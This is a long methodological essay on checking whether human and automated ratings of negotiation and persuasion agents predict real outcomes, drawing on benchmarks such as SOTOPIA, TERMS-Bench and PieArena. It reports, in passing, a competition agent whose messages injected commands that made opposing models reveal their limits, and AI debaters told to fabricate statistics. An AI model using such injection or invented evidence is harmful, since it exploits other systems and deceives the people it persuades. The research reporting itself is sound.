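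*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) examined tactics in a board game with a definite score. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They negotiate in private before each set of moves and are not bound by their promises. A language model labelled eight tactics in the messages from 4,000 games between people. The study measured success by how many supply centres a player gained each game year and whether the player won the game.

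Players who used more of any of the eight tactics tended to make larger gains, but they also wrote more. Li and colleagues therefore fitted a regression to estimate how gains change with one tactic while the other tactics and the amount of text stay the same.

| Tactic | Correlation with supply centres gained | Coefficient after allowing for the amount of text |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing game moves | 0.24 | 0.54 |
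| Building rapport | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Sharing information about other players | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| Giving reasons | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Apologising | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Complimenting | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Reassuring | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Sharing personal thoughts | 0.13 | −0.05 |

After this adjustment, only two tactics, discussing moves and building rapport, were still associated with larger gains. Compliments and apologies made no measurable difference, and the other four tactics were associated with smaller gains. The coefficient for rapport is 0.51 in the paper's text and 0.41 in its table, but both are clearly positive.

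The negative coefficients should be interpreted with caution. Tactics that often occur together are hard to separate statistically, and the regression also lets each tactic's effect vary with the amount of text, so no single coefficient gives its total effect. Players may also reassure an ally because their alliance is already in trouble. Similarly, a player who is about to capture a supply centre has more moves to discuss, which could explain part of the largest positive coefficient.

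Cause is also unclear in the final results. Among players with five supply centres, eventual winners used about 20 tactics a year and losers about 12.5. Comparing players with equal numbers of centres removes some of the effect of being ahead, but the tactic count still partly measures how much people talked. When Li and colleagues used tactics and message length to predict whether a player would gain centres, their models were right about 61% of the time, compared with a baseline of 50%.

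Discussing moves is the tactic with the strongest link to success. It covers plans, questions and proposals about what each player will do next, and has little to do with eloquence. In the tracker sale, the nearest equivalent is a concrete offer such as "I can do $18", which scores at most a 4 on SAVOIR's scale.

How well a tactic works also depends on who hears it. In DeepMind's experiments, participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 outcome comparisons. A rubric that rewards a tactic because it worked in one country, or in a board game, could therefore mislead raters in other settings.

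### Why raters may overvalue tactics

A named move, such as a compliment or a deadline, is probably easier to spot than a good judgement of the buyer's patience. When Li and colleagues compared labels from language models with those from experts, agreement was high for apologies and compliments, the two tactics with no measurable link to gains after controlling for the amount of text. Discussing moves and building rapport, which did go with success, were harder to label consistently.

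This pattern fits the explanation but does not prove it. It covers only eight tactics, and Li and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which can look high for rare labels such as apologies and compliments. More importantly, the experts only marked whether a tactic was present. To show that people overvalue tactics, researchers would also have to ask them how skilful each message was.

Restraint is harder for raters to credit than a visible tactic because it adds no message to the transcript. The best response to the customer who wanted time to think about the fitness tracker, for example, might have been to leave him alone for a week. The eight Diplomacy tactics and DeepMind's eight cues all describe things a speaker does, so neither study can show whether holding back works better.

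Researchers could test this explanation with pairs of dialogues that have the same offers, the same replies from the buyer and the same final price. In one version the seller only names prices, while in the other the seller also praises the tracker and tells a story about finding lost keys. If raters score the second version higher for effectiveness, they are rewarding talk that affected neither the buyer's replies nor the price. Ideally, different raters would score each version so that nobody notices the difference.

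Textbooks and training courses may add to the problem by teaching people labels for tactics. Someone who has learned about anchoring may credit Benjamin with it for defending his $20 price, while someone who doesn't know the term might notice only that he conceded $2.50. SAVOIR's scale gives every rater such labels, in brackets at its top level.

Feng and colleagues' study can't separate the effect of these labels from that of the replies, because every expert used the same scale. An experiment could give half the raters that scale and the other half a version without the words in brackets. If SAVOIR's lead over the earlier agent were smaller in the second group, the labels would account for part of it. Comparing ratings from sales trainers with those from people who have never studied negotiation would test whether prior knowledge has the same effect.

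Raters may also be less demanding when a reply explains itself. Cai and colleagues tested this experimentally, but only with language models as judges. The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of right ones when the answers came without an explanation. When the answers came with a plain explanation, they rejected 29.7% of wrong answers and 12.6% of right ones. The explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer, with no clear change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

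Supporting text made the judges more likely to accept an answer only when it fit that answer. When Cai and colleagues attached generic filler unrelated to the question, the judges became slightly more likely to reject the answer. When the explanation came from a different question, the judges rejected more of the wrong answers, 74.5% in total. Of the wrong answers that a judge had called definitely incorrect, the same judge accepted 36–39% when they came with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when they came with filler.

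A similar effect in people could favour Benjamin's reply. He says that the tracker has been reliable, which gives the rater a reason to think his price is sound, whereas "The price is $20" gives none. The rater might then judge his strategy sensible without asking whether Donovan will pay. Cai and colleagues' results make this plausible, but people reading a negotiation may behave differently from models given charts and medical scans.

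The effect can be easy to miss in a validation study. The judges' overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, because they accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Lenient raters could look accurate for the same reason if a strategy study tests them mainly on good replies. Like the practice set, the test set needs many well-worded replies that fail, and researchers should report the raters' errors on good and bad replies separately.

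Raters who see only the reply also can't check their first impression against the result. Showing them how the dialogue ended would help, but it would introduce outcome bias.

### When tactics deserve credit

Some tactics do help, and a rubric that ignored them all would miss real skill. In another of Su and colleagues' cases, two agents try to sell running shoes to the same kind of simulated customer, who is training for a marathon. One asks how far he runs each week and on what surface, recommends a shoe to suit and offers to place the order. The other asks about brand and colour, then offers to describe a list of options. The first agent scored 8.5 and the second 4.2. By the end, the first agent's customer had decided to buy, while the second's was still waiting for a recommendation.

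Like the fitness tracker case, this is a single example with no human buyer. The two cases suggest that timing matters more than whether the agent pushes for a sale. An offer to place the order suits a customer who has just described what he needs but annoys one who has just asked to be left alone. A level description could therefore credit a direct request for the sale only when the customer has shown interest.

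Studies with human audiences also show that wording and content can change results. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments on political persuasion in which the amount of factual information in a chatbot's messages mattered more than personalisation. Noels and colleagues describe a study in which evaluators were more likely to offer compensation after ChatGPT rewrote consumer complaints to make them clearer and more professional. Raters would be right to reward these qualities in those settings.

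Outcomes are also too noisy for one failed sale to discredit a tactic. Suppose asking Donovan when he needs the tracker raises the seller's chance of getting more than $17.30 for it from 50% to 60%. A seller who asks will still miss the goal four times in ten. A study would need about 390 attempts with the question and 390 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Rollouts can supply that many attempts, though the researcher should confirm any large effect with real buyers. An experienced rater who credits the question could be right even if a comparison of 30 dialogues finds no benefit.

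Some tactics matter even when they don't affect the outcome. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. A manipulative attempt does process harm by undermining a person's ability to reason and decide freely, and it also does outcome harm if the person then believes or does something against their own interests. On this view, the 30.3% of replies with manipulative cues are a problem even though they changed no more minds about policy than the other version's replies did. The European Union's AI Act is narrower, banning manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

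Deception can also be effective. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told AI debaters to make up plausible statistics. When the debaters used these in personalised arguments, they shifted people's positions significantly more than standard human arguments did. A safety evaluation should score legitimacy separately from success, because a deceptive attempt that rarely works on one audience can still do harm and may work more often on another.

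## Checking ratings against the goals agents achieve

To find out whether highly rated agents really do better, a researcher has to compare the ratings with results that the raters had no part in producing. This takes five steps:

1. Choose an outcome, and write down how to calculate it before collecting any ratings.
2. Run every agent through the same scenarios many times, with several different partners.
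3. Have raters score a random sample of the replies or dialogues without seeing how they ended.
4. Compare each agent's average rating with its average outcome.
5. Change the style of some replies without changing their results, and see whether the ratings move.

### Choosing an outcome

The best outcomes for checking ratings are those a program can record, such as a price or a donation. SOTOPIA's goal score is a weaker check, because a judge gives it after reading the dialogue and may admire the same tactics as the raters. Half of SalesLLM's final score has the same problem.

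In a sale, the simplest outcome is the seller's gain, which is the price minus the lowest price he would accept. But nobody can gain much from a buyer who will pay only a few cents above that limit. Dividing by the distance between the two sides' limits allows for this:

share of the available gain = (price − seller's limit) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

Suppose Benjamin won't sell the item tracker for less than $17.30 and Donovan will pay up to $19. A sale would then give them a combined gain of $1.70.

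| Result | Benjamin's gain | His share if Donovan's limit is $19 | His share if Donovan's limit is $18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold at $18 | $0.70 | 41% | 100% |
| Sold at $17.50 | $0.20 | 12% | 29% |
| No sale | $0 | 0% | 0% |
| Sold at $15.75 | −$1.55 | −91% | −221% |

A player's share of the available gain depends heavily on both players' limits, so the researcher should write those limits into the players' instructions instead of guessing them afterwards. In SOTOPIA, Benjamin's goal is to sell for more than $17.30, but his limit may be lower. If he would accept $15 and Donovan would pay up to $19, a sale at $17.50 earns Benjamin 63% of the available gain.

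*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to business-school exercises, some with several terms, such as salary, start date and location. Each side's gain is what the contract is worth to it minus what walking away is worth. Its "pie share" is its gain divided by the two sides' total gain. With several terms, good trades can enlarge the total, so a negotiator who takes 40% of 10 points (4 points) does better than one who takes 60% of 6 (3.6 points). Researchers should therefore report the gain as well as the share. The method assumes that people can put a number on each term and add the numbers up, which Zhu and colleagues admit is often hard in practice.

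The time agents take to reach a deal can matter too. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports the share of the possible gain both with and without a deduction for each round of delay.

To measure persuasion, researchers can ask people the same question before and after the conversation, then subtract the change in a group that had no such conversation. If support for a policy rises from 40 to 52 among people who talked to the agent and from 40 to 44 among those who didn't, the agent's effect is 8 points. Behaviour, such as giving up part of a real cash bonus in the DeepMind experiments, is harder to fake than a stated opinion.

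### Counting the deals that fail

Outcome averages should include failed negotiations. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a failed negotiation as a gain of zero. Each agent bargains over one price with a simulated partner in the same 1,800 episodes. A deal is possible in 1,200 of them. For those episodes, an agent's average share of the available gain equals its agreement rate multiplied by its average share in completed deals.

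| Agent | Agreement when a deal was possible | Share in completed deals | Share over all possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| Fixed rule | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |

GLM-5.1 got the best terms when it closed a deal, but Claude Opus 4.6 earned slightly more overall because it lost fewer deals. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) found a similar tradeoff among agents that buy from suppliers, where those that gained most per deal sometimes held out until the talks failed. Doubao's row shows that the agreement rate alone is a poor measure of results. The fixed rule, which gives up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer, earned twice as much as GPT-4o-mini.

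In the other 600 episodes the two limits don't overlap, so any agreement costs at least one side money and the right result is no deal. A validation study needs some cases like these, because otherwise an agent that agrees to everything will look reliable.

Leaving out failed talks can reverse a conclusion. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all of which ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations with one another. GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions for warmth from 0 to 100. In negotiations over several issues, each extra point of warmth was associated with 2.6 more points earned on average when failed talks counted, but 0.6 fewer when only completed deals did. Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, though on slightly worse terms.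 A rater who prefers warm agents would therefore seem right only if failed talks were counted.

### The partner's later goodwill

A price also does not measure how the partner feels afterwards, which matters if the two will deal with each other again. In the competition, the agent that claimed the most value used a hybrid method called Inject+Voss. Its messages contained commands that made opposing models reveal what they would accept, and it then pressed them whenever they offered less than that. It ranked in the bottom 4% of agents on its partners' ratings of the experience. Its success is also poor evidence of bargaining skill, because the commands work only on language models.

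An agent can claim a lot of value and still earn goodwill. The agent with the best combined results was in the top 7% for value claimed and the top 3% for goodwill. It prepared at length before each negotiation and hid its notes from the other side.

In Zhu and colleagues' own tournament, models with better reputations, judged from the transcripts, tended to win slightly smaller shares of the pie. An increase of one unit in reputation was associated with a decrease of 22.8 percentage points in pie share, but reputation scores ranged only from about 0.55 to 0.65, so the difference between the best- and worst-regarded models corresponds to about 2.3 points.

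The competition's goodwill scores also have weaknesses. Other agents gave the scores, which correlated at 0.54 with people's. They also seem to reflect little beyond whether the talks succeeded. In price negotiations, the scores had a spread of 1.14 points around the values predicted from warmth and dominance, but only 0.15 among completed deals. And because the agents never met again, nobody knows whether goodwill would have helped them later. A tracker study could test this by having the same seller offer Donovan a second item a week later.

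### Why one result is weak evidence

A seller can get a good price through luck, an easy buyer or an easy role. In Zhang and colleagues' figures, luck can hide the difference between two models. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.694 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.606. Opus's margin of error of 0.014 over 1,200 episodes implies a standard deviation of about 0.25 for single episodes. If each model negotiated once, Opus would do better only about 60% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each model would need about 125 negotiations.

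Vaccaro and colleagues reached a similar number using a different method. They drew random samples from their preliminary results and reran the competition 1,000 times for each sample size. With 100 to 200 negotiations per agent, the same agent usually won at least 95% of the reruns.

To separate skill from role, Zhu and colleagues model the expected difference between two agents' pie shares:

expected difference = tanh(η/2), where η = (θ_A − θ_B) + γx + φ

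Here θ is each agent's skill, γ is the effect of speaking first, and x is 1 if agent A speaks first and −1 if B does. The last term, φ, is the advantage of A's role in that scenario. Suppose two agents are equally skilled and speaking first makes no difference, but A's role has an advantage of 0.4. The expected difference is then tanh(0.2), or about 0.20, so A takes about 60% and B about 40%.

The model needs data in which agents swap roles. In 68 completed negotiations with business students over a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gain, but it was always the buyer. A role advantage like the one just described would produce the same split between equally skilled negotiators. In 40 completed negotiations over a job, with roles balanced, the students took 53.8%, which is not significantly different from half. The second exercise had more issues to negotiate and the students had just been coached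 for it, so the change in roles may not be the only reason GPT-5's lead disappeared.

### Changing the partner

The choice of partner can affect goal scores more than the choice of agent. Feng and colleagues' results put SAVOIR's goal score at 7.18 with GPT-4o as the partner and about 5.5 with Gemini-3-Pro. This difference of about 1.7 points is more than three times SAVOIR's lead over the earlier agent with GPT-4o as the partner.

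Su and colleagues found that changing an agent's conversation partner often changes how agents rank, rather than lowering all their scores equally. Scores with the two simulated customers, GPT-4o and the specially trained CustomerLM, correlated at only 0.57 in Chinese and 0.24 in English. These figures are imprecise because they come from 15 agents, and the 95% intervals are roughly 0.08 to 0.84 for Chinese and −0.31 to 0.67 for English.

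In Chinese, GLM-4-9B ranked eighth with the GPT-4o customer and first with CustomerLM. In English, Doubao-1.5-pro fell from second to eleventh. When three leading agents kept trying after a refusal in Chinese, their ranking with one customer was the reverse of their ranking with the other.

CustomerLM is probably the more realistic of the two. In a test against real conversations, GPT-4o slipped into the salesperson's role in 17.4% of its turns, compared with 8.8% for CustomerLM. Even so, if these two customers are typical, a perfect measure of general selling skill would correlate at only √0.24, or about 0.49, with the English scores from a single customer. According to the Spearman–Brown formula, with customers in place of raters, an average score would need about 13 customers in English and about three in Chinese to reach a reliability of 0.8.

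Changing the goods may matter less than changing the partner. Zhang and colleagues replaced their invented prices with price histories of 831 Amazon products but kept the same simulated partner. Across 11 models, the rank correlation between results with the invented prices and results with the Amazon prices was 0.90. A study with a fixed budget should probably spend more on new partners than on new goods.

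The partner also determines which skills can affect the result. In TERMS-Bench, a fixed random policy decides whether the partner accepts, leaves or makes another offer. Its formulas use the prices, the round and the partner's hidden character, but have no term for what the agent says. GPT-5.2 only puts the policy's decisions into words. This design makes episodes easy to repeat and removes the need for a judge, but a seller who could charm a real buyer into paying more would get no better price here. Strategy ratings that failed to predict results in TERMS-Bench might therefore still predict results with people.

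### Rollouts and SAVOIR's value function

Final prices are a poor measure of any single reply's effect, because the rest of the conversation also affects them. Rollouts can isolate that effect. In an invented example, a researcher runs 20 rollouts after each of two answers to Donovan, with limits of $17.30 and $19 as before.

| Reply | Sales in 20 rollouts | Goal met | Average gain | Average share |
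|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How about we compromise at $17.50?" | 12 at $17.50 | 60% | $0.12 | 7% |
| "I can do $18." | 8 at $18 | 40% | $0.28 | 16% |

The first reply is better if the only goal is to sell for more than $17.30, but the second is better if the amount matters. A researcher who chose between these outcomes after seeing the ratings could make either reply look better.

Feng and colleagues use rollouts to calculate SAVOIR's training rewards. They take a set S of the agent's utterances, rebuild the conversation from only those utterances and the partner's answers to them, and simulate what follows. The value of the set is the average score of J simulated conversations:

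v(S) = (1/J) Σ U(τ_j)

Each τ_j is a complete conversation, and U is its weighted score for goal completion, relationship and knowledge. In the worked example, Mia wants to finish a video game level while her friend wants help with a speech. The value is 5.0 with none of her four utterances and 7.5 with only the third, a concrete offer to finish in five minutes and then outline the speech. It is 8.0 with all four and 6.8 with all but the third.

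The third utterance therefore adds 2.5 by itself but only 1.2 when the others are present. Its Shapley value, its average contribution over every order in which the four utterances could be added, is 1.5. Her other utterances have values of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3, and the four values add up to the total improvement of 3.0.

SAVOIR then rescales the values so that the lowest in each dialogue becomes 0 and the highest 10. Mia's closing remark, which added 0.3, gets a 0. A validation study should use the values from before rescaling, because rescaling gives every dialogue a 10, even one in which nothing the agent said helped much.

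The study would also need more rollouts. SAVOIR uses two for each set of utterances. If the standard deviation of scores across rollouts is 1 point, the difference between two averages of two rollouts each has a standard error of 1 point, which is large compared with a contribution of 1.5. With 20 rollouts on each side, the standard error falls to 0.32. SAVOIR combines many sets for each dialogue, which removes some of this noise, but a direct comparison of two replies can't rely on that.

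More rollouts can't correct a bad simulation. If the simulated Donovan gives in to any polite request, polite replies will get high values. The scoring model may also err by rewarding a compliment that doesn't change the price. SOTOPIA's scoring system both supplied SAVOIR's rewards and measured its success, so the agent's goal scores are not an independent check on the experts' ratings. In a sale, the researcher can use the price as the score instead, and can test the simulated buyer by making the same offers to a few dozen real ones.

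### Which correlation matters

Ratings can predict which conversations go well and still rank the agents in the wrong order. O'Keefe shows how with invented data in which four people rate the persuasiveness of each of three messages, and each person also has a score for how far they were persuaded. O'Keefe's review found that the higher-rated of two messages was the more effective one only 58% of the time.

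| Message | Judged persuasiveness | Actual effect on the same people | Average judgement | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52, 62, 72, 82 | 48, 58, 68, 78 | 67 | 63 |
| B | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 65 | 65 |
| C | 48, 58, 68, 78 | 52, 62, 72, 82 | 63 | 67 |

Across the 12 people, the rating a person gave a message correlates at 0.96 with how much it persuaded them. People who gave ratings in the 80s were persuaded far more than those who gave ratings around 50. But the higher a message's average rating, the less it persuaded people on average. This has little effect on the correlation, because ratings of the same message differ by up to 30 points, while the messages' average ratings differ by only 4.

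Suppose that A, B and C are selling agents, and that each agent's four scores come from conversations with the same range of buyers, from the stingiest to the most generous. A generous buyer pays a high price and makes the seller look skilful, so ratings and results rise together within each agent. A researcher who pooled the 12 dialogues would report a correlation of 0.96 between ratings and results, but would pick the worst agent by relying on the ratings.

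O'Keefe suggests a similar explanation for real correlations between judgement and effect. Smokers who are already close to quitting may find an anti-smoking advert convincing and later quit, even if the advert did not influence them.

Defenders of such ratings cite an average correlation of 0.41, which has the same weakness. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007) combined 40 results on judged effectiveness and attitude, and adjusted the figure upwards for measurement error. When O'Keefe ranked messages instead of people, the average correlation across 35 studies was −0.05. This figure is rough because a study of only two messages can only give 1 or −1. The mistake is easy to make, and O'Keefe quotes a passage from his own earlier review as a clear example of it.

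Su and colleagues also compared human and automated scores across dialogues. They calculated the correlation separately for each of four models, and the average was 0.86. This doesn't show that people and the program would rank the models in the same order.

A low correlation across dialogues can be just as misleading. In Zhang and colleagues' results, average shares for the models other than GPT-4o-mini have a standard deviation of about 0.05, compared with 0.25 for shares in single negotiations, so even a rating that measured each model's average perfectly would correlate at only about 0.2 with individual results.

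The right correlation depends on the claim:

| Claim | What to correlate |
|---|---|
| Raters can tell which conversations will end well | The rating and outcome of each dialogue |
| The ratings rank agents correctly | The average rating and average outcome of each agent |
| Raters can pick the better reply | The rating and average rollout result of each reply to the same message |

### How many agents a comparison needs

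The sample size for a claim about ranking agents is the number of agents, no matter how many dialogues each one contributes. Three agents will fall in the same order on two unrelated measures one time in six. With five agents, a correlation has to reach 0.88 to be statistically significant.

| True correlation across agents | Agents needed for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 |
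| 0.7 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 85 |

These numbers assume that every agent's averages are precise. If the average ratings have a reliability of 0.8 and the average outcomes have a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.7 will appear as 0.7 × √(0.8 × 0.6), or about 0.48. The study will then need 31 agents instead of 14.

*PieArena*'s main tournament and TERMS-Bench each compared 13 models, which is barely enough to detect a strong relationship. Different instructions can easily turn one model into many agents, as the 2025 competition did. But a study that used only one model would show whether raters can tell good instructions from bad ones, and they might still misjudge a new model with an unfamiliar style. Ten models with three sets of instructions each would be a reasonable compromise, though agents that share a model are not fully independent.

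### Controlled tests

A few controlled tests can show why raters prefer one agent, which a correlation across agents can't. The first test adds talk that doesn't affect the outcome, such as a compliment. A simulator like TERMS-Bench's is ideal for this because, with the same prices and random seed, its partner makes the same decisions whatever the seller says. If the plain version averages 3.2 and the version with added talk averages 3.9, raters gave the extra 0.7 points for talk that didn't improve the result.

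A rater might fairly object that a compliment would have helped with a human buyer. The researcher should therefore also try both versions on real buyers, and treat the 0.7 as a fault in the scale only if the compliment makes little difference with them too.

In the second test, half the raters use the scale without its tactic labels. If elaborate replies score 1.2 points higher than plain ones with the labels and 0.5 points higher without them, the labels account for 0.7 points of the difference, provided both groups scored the same replies.

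The third test sets style against results. The researcher collects plain and elaborate replies to the same offers, tries each one on at least 20 buyers, and keeps those that clearly raise or lower the seller's average gain. Raters then score them without seeing any results. Average ratings might look like this invented set:

| | Replies that raise the gain | Replies that lower the gain |
|---|---|---|
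| Plain | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Elaborate | 4.3 | 3.9 |

Here a better result adds 0.4 points to the score and an elaborate style adds 1.2, so raters score an elaborate reply that loses money above a plain one that makes money. The test needs all four combinations of style and result. If it included only plain replies that make money and elaborate replies that lose it, raters who dislike flattery would pass without knowing anything about bargaining.

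Another check is to have raters choose between a plain winner and an elaborate loser. Over 40 independent pairs, picking the winner at least 27 times is significantly better than chance, and picking it 13 times or fewer is significantly worse.

### Deciding whether to keep the scale

The researcher should set the pass marks before seeing any data. Those below are suggestions for a scale meant to rank agents.

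| Verdict | Correlation across agents | Controlled tests |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Clearly above zero, and similar with new partners | Results move the ratings more than style does |
| Limited | Clearly above zero with some partners or tasks only | Style adds points, but raters still tell winning replies from losing ones |
| Rejected | Close to zero or negative, with a narrow interval | Elaborate losers beat plain winners |

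A scale that predicts results poorly may still be useful if researchers claim only what the evidence supports. If ratings predict prices with impatient buyers but not with patient ones, researchers can report the ratings for impatient buyers only. A scale that fails as a measure of results could also be renamed, for example to "use of bargaining tactics", as long as nobody uses it to choose the best seller.

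A scale can also pass one kind of test and fail the other. Suppose its ratings rank 30 agents well, but raters add 0.7 points for empty compliments. If the better agents happen to give more compliments, the ranking would still hold for those 30, but telling a weak agent to flatter its buyers could raise its rating without improving its sales.

Weak evidence doesn't justify rejecting a scale either. A correlation of zero from six agents has a 95% interval from about −0.8 to 0.8, so the scale could be excellent or harmful. With 50 agents, the interval would run from −0.28 to 0.28, and the researcher could conclude that the ratings are of little use for predicting which agent will get the better price.

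## Using the ratings to test automated judges and train agents

Researchers check an automated judge by comparing its scores with people's scores for the same dialogues, as Su and colleagues did for SalesLLM. They usually give the judge the raters' rubric. If the scores match poorly, they reword the instructions or add some human scores as examples, and they keep the version that matches best.

Each of these steps can pass the raters' preference for visible tactics on to the judge. The rubric may name tactics, as SAVOIR's does, and the examples may include high scores for them. Choosing the version that best matches the raters is then more likely to select a judge with the same preference.

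### Why agreement can't reveal a shared error

Suppose a rater's score for a reply is the sum of three independent parts with equal variance: the reply's real effect on the result, its visible tactics, and random error. Judge A scores the same way, but with its own random error. Judge B's scores contain only the real effect and random error.

| | Correlation with one rater | Correlation with the real effect |
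|---|---|---|
| Judge A, which rewards tactics | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Judge B, which ignores them | 0.41 | 0.71 |

A researcher who chose the judge that agreed more with human raters would keep Judge A, although Judge B better measures what replies achieve. Averaging ten raters would raise the correlations with people to 0.80 for Judge A and 0.49 for Judge B, which would make the wrong choice look even safer. Filling in the last column requires evidence from outside the ratings, such as final prices or rollouts.

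### GPT-4 as judge and teacher in 2024

For SOTOPIA-π, Wang, Yu and colleagues used GPT-4's scores to train Mistral-7B, a small open model. GPT-4 wrote 100 role-play tasks, and models played each one ten times. In behaviour cloning, Mistral learned to imitate conversations between two copies of GPT-4, mostly ones that GPT-4 had scored highly for goal completion. In self-reinforcement, it learned from its own conversations, but only the top-scoring 20% on each task. The best agent was trained by behaviour cloning and then self-reinforcement.

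GPT-4 and human raters then scored the same 28 dialogues for each agent, all from SOTOPIA's hard subset.

| Agent | GPT-4's goal score | People's goal score | Gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Cloning only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| Cloning, then self-reinforcement | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
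| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

GPT-4 rated the best agent nearly as highly as itself, but human raters put it almost a full point behind GPT-4. Training raised Mistral's score by 2.46 points when GPT-4 was the judge and by 1.40 points, a little over half as much, when people were.

The agent may have learned to produce what GPT-4 overrates, but the use of two training methods makes the cause hard to identify. Most of the extra gap appeared with cloning, which also taught Mistral to write like GPT-4, and a model may score text higher when it resembles its own. Self-reinforcement alone is a better test of learning from scores, and it widened the gap by only 0.28 points while the correlation with human ratings rose. With 28 dialogues per agent, chance could also explain the fall in correlation from 0.76 to 0.58.

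The partners' scores suggest another explanation. GPT-3.5 played the partner in every conversation, and people rated its goal completion 2.98 with untrained Mistral and 5.55 with the best trained agent, which itself scored only 4.29. When GPT-4 was the agent, it scored 5.25 and its partner 3.64. Wang, Yu and colleagues think the trained agents reached agreements that satisfied both sides more often. In a negotiation, though, the same pattern could mean that the agent was giving too much away and that GPT-4, as the judge, was counting a friendly ending as success.

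### When judges match people better than people match each other

Newer automated judges can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026), language models played assistants and customers who were booking hotels and restaurants. Two people and two automated judges, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, compared 175 pairs of dialogues and either chose the assistant that the customer would find more satisfying or called a tie. The people agreed with the judges in 59.0% of ratings and with each other in 47.4% of pairs.

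Ties explain part of the difference. People called a tie in 22% of their ratings, but Gemma did so in only 0.6% of pairs and GPT-5-mini in 7.4%. If ties were spread at random, at least one of two people would call a tie in about 39% of pairs, compared with about 25% for a person and a judge. When one rater calls a tie and the other picks a winner, they disagree, so this alone would put agreement between people about 5 points below agreement between people and judges. The observed difference was nearly 12 points.

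When neither side called a tie, people still agreed with the judges more often (76.3% of the time) than with each other (65.1%). The judges' choices were probably less erratic than any one person's. If every person independently picks the more popular assistant with the same probability, that probability must be about 78% for two people to agree 65.1% of the time. A judge would then have to pick the popular assistant about 98% of the time to agree with people 76.3% of the time. This simple model shows how a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other by predicting the popular choice, even when most people prefer the wrong reply.

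In this study, the judges rated assistants told to adapt to the customer's behaviour above unadapted ones on satisfaction, by 60% to 35%. However, the adapted assistants scored lower on truthfulness, averaging 4.61 out of 5 compared with 4.71. The difference is small but statistically significant.

Ratings also depend on which question the judges are asked. When the researchers told assistants that a customer was disagreeable, the judges' average score for adapting to the customer rose from 1.29 to 3.17 out of 5. Yet the judges thought customers would prefer those assistants in only 32% of comparisons, because two of the three models had returned the customer's hostility. A reward for adaptation alone would have encouraged that hostility.

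### People and models can prefer different styles

*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a language model that persuades by openly discussing how likely it is to exaggerate. A car seller using this approach might admit that he would praise a bad car 80% of the time, then argue that his praise still makes it more likely that the car is good. One version of the model shows the probability calculations, and another makes the same argument in everyday language. The paper compares both with two ordinary persuaders, using 25 AI researchers and four language models as judges.

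According to the paper's discussion, people preferred the everyday version and models preferred the one with calculations. The detailed counts only partly support this. For logical coherence, models chose the version with calculations 55 times and the everyday version 20 times. For persuasiveness, models chose the version with calculations 29 times and the everyday version 38 times, while people chose the version with calculations 45 times and the everyday version 41 times.

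People and the models disagreed more about whether the new approach works at all. In 100 comparisons with an ordinary persuader, people judged the new approach more persuasive 61 times, while the models did so only 42 times. A researcher who relied on the models would have rejected the method that people preferred. Neither group's choices show which dialogues would change someone's mind.

Calculations may also sway both people and models more than they should. Some of the human judges said the calculations gave "a sense of authority" even when the judges had not fully checked them. In a separate experiment, He, Liu and colleagues used one language model to persuade another that knew the method. Correct calculations succeeded 80% of the time, wrong ones 56%, and irrelevant ones in the same format 75%. If impressive but irrelevant arithmetic raises scores from both people and models, their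 agreement will hide the error, much as plausible explanations misled the judges in JUPE.

### Testing judges against results

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-v3.2 as a judge against recorded changes of view. On the Reddit forum Change My View, people post an opinion and award a "delta" to replies that change it. The model scored old discussions from 1 to 9 for conversation quality, how well the arguments suited the poster, and persuasive effect.

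The researchers measured its accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen successful discussion gets a higher score than an unsuccessful one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50%.

| What the judge scored | AUC |
|---|---|
| Conversation quality | 76.6% |
| Fit with the poster | 75.0% |
| Persuasive effect | 96.0% |
| Persuasive effect, with a simulated final reply from the poster | 66.9% |

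The judge apparently read the poster's final reply, which makes the 96.0% AUC less impressive. If Donovan writes "OK, $17.50", the judge can tell that Benjamin made the sale without understanding selling. When a language model wrote the final reply instead, the AUC fell to 66.9% with a profile of the poster and 60.5% without one. These lower figures reflect errors by both the simulated poster and the judge, so they don't show how well the judge alone can predict an unseen reaction.

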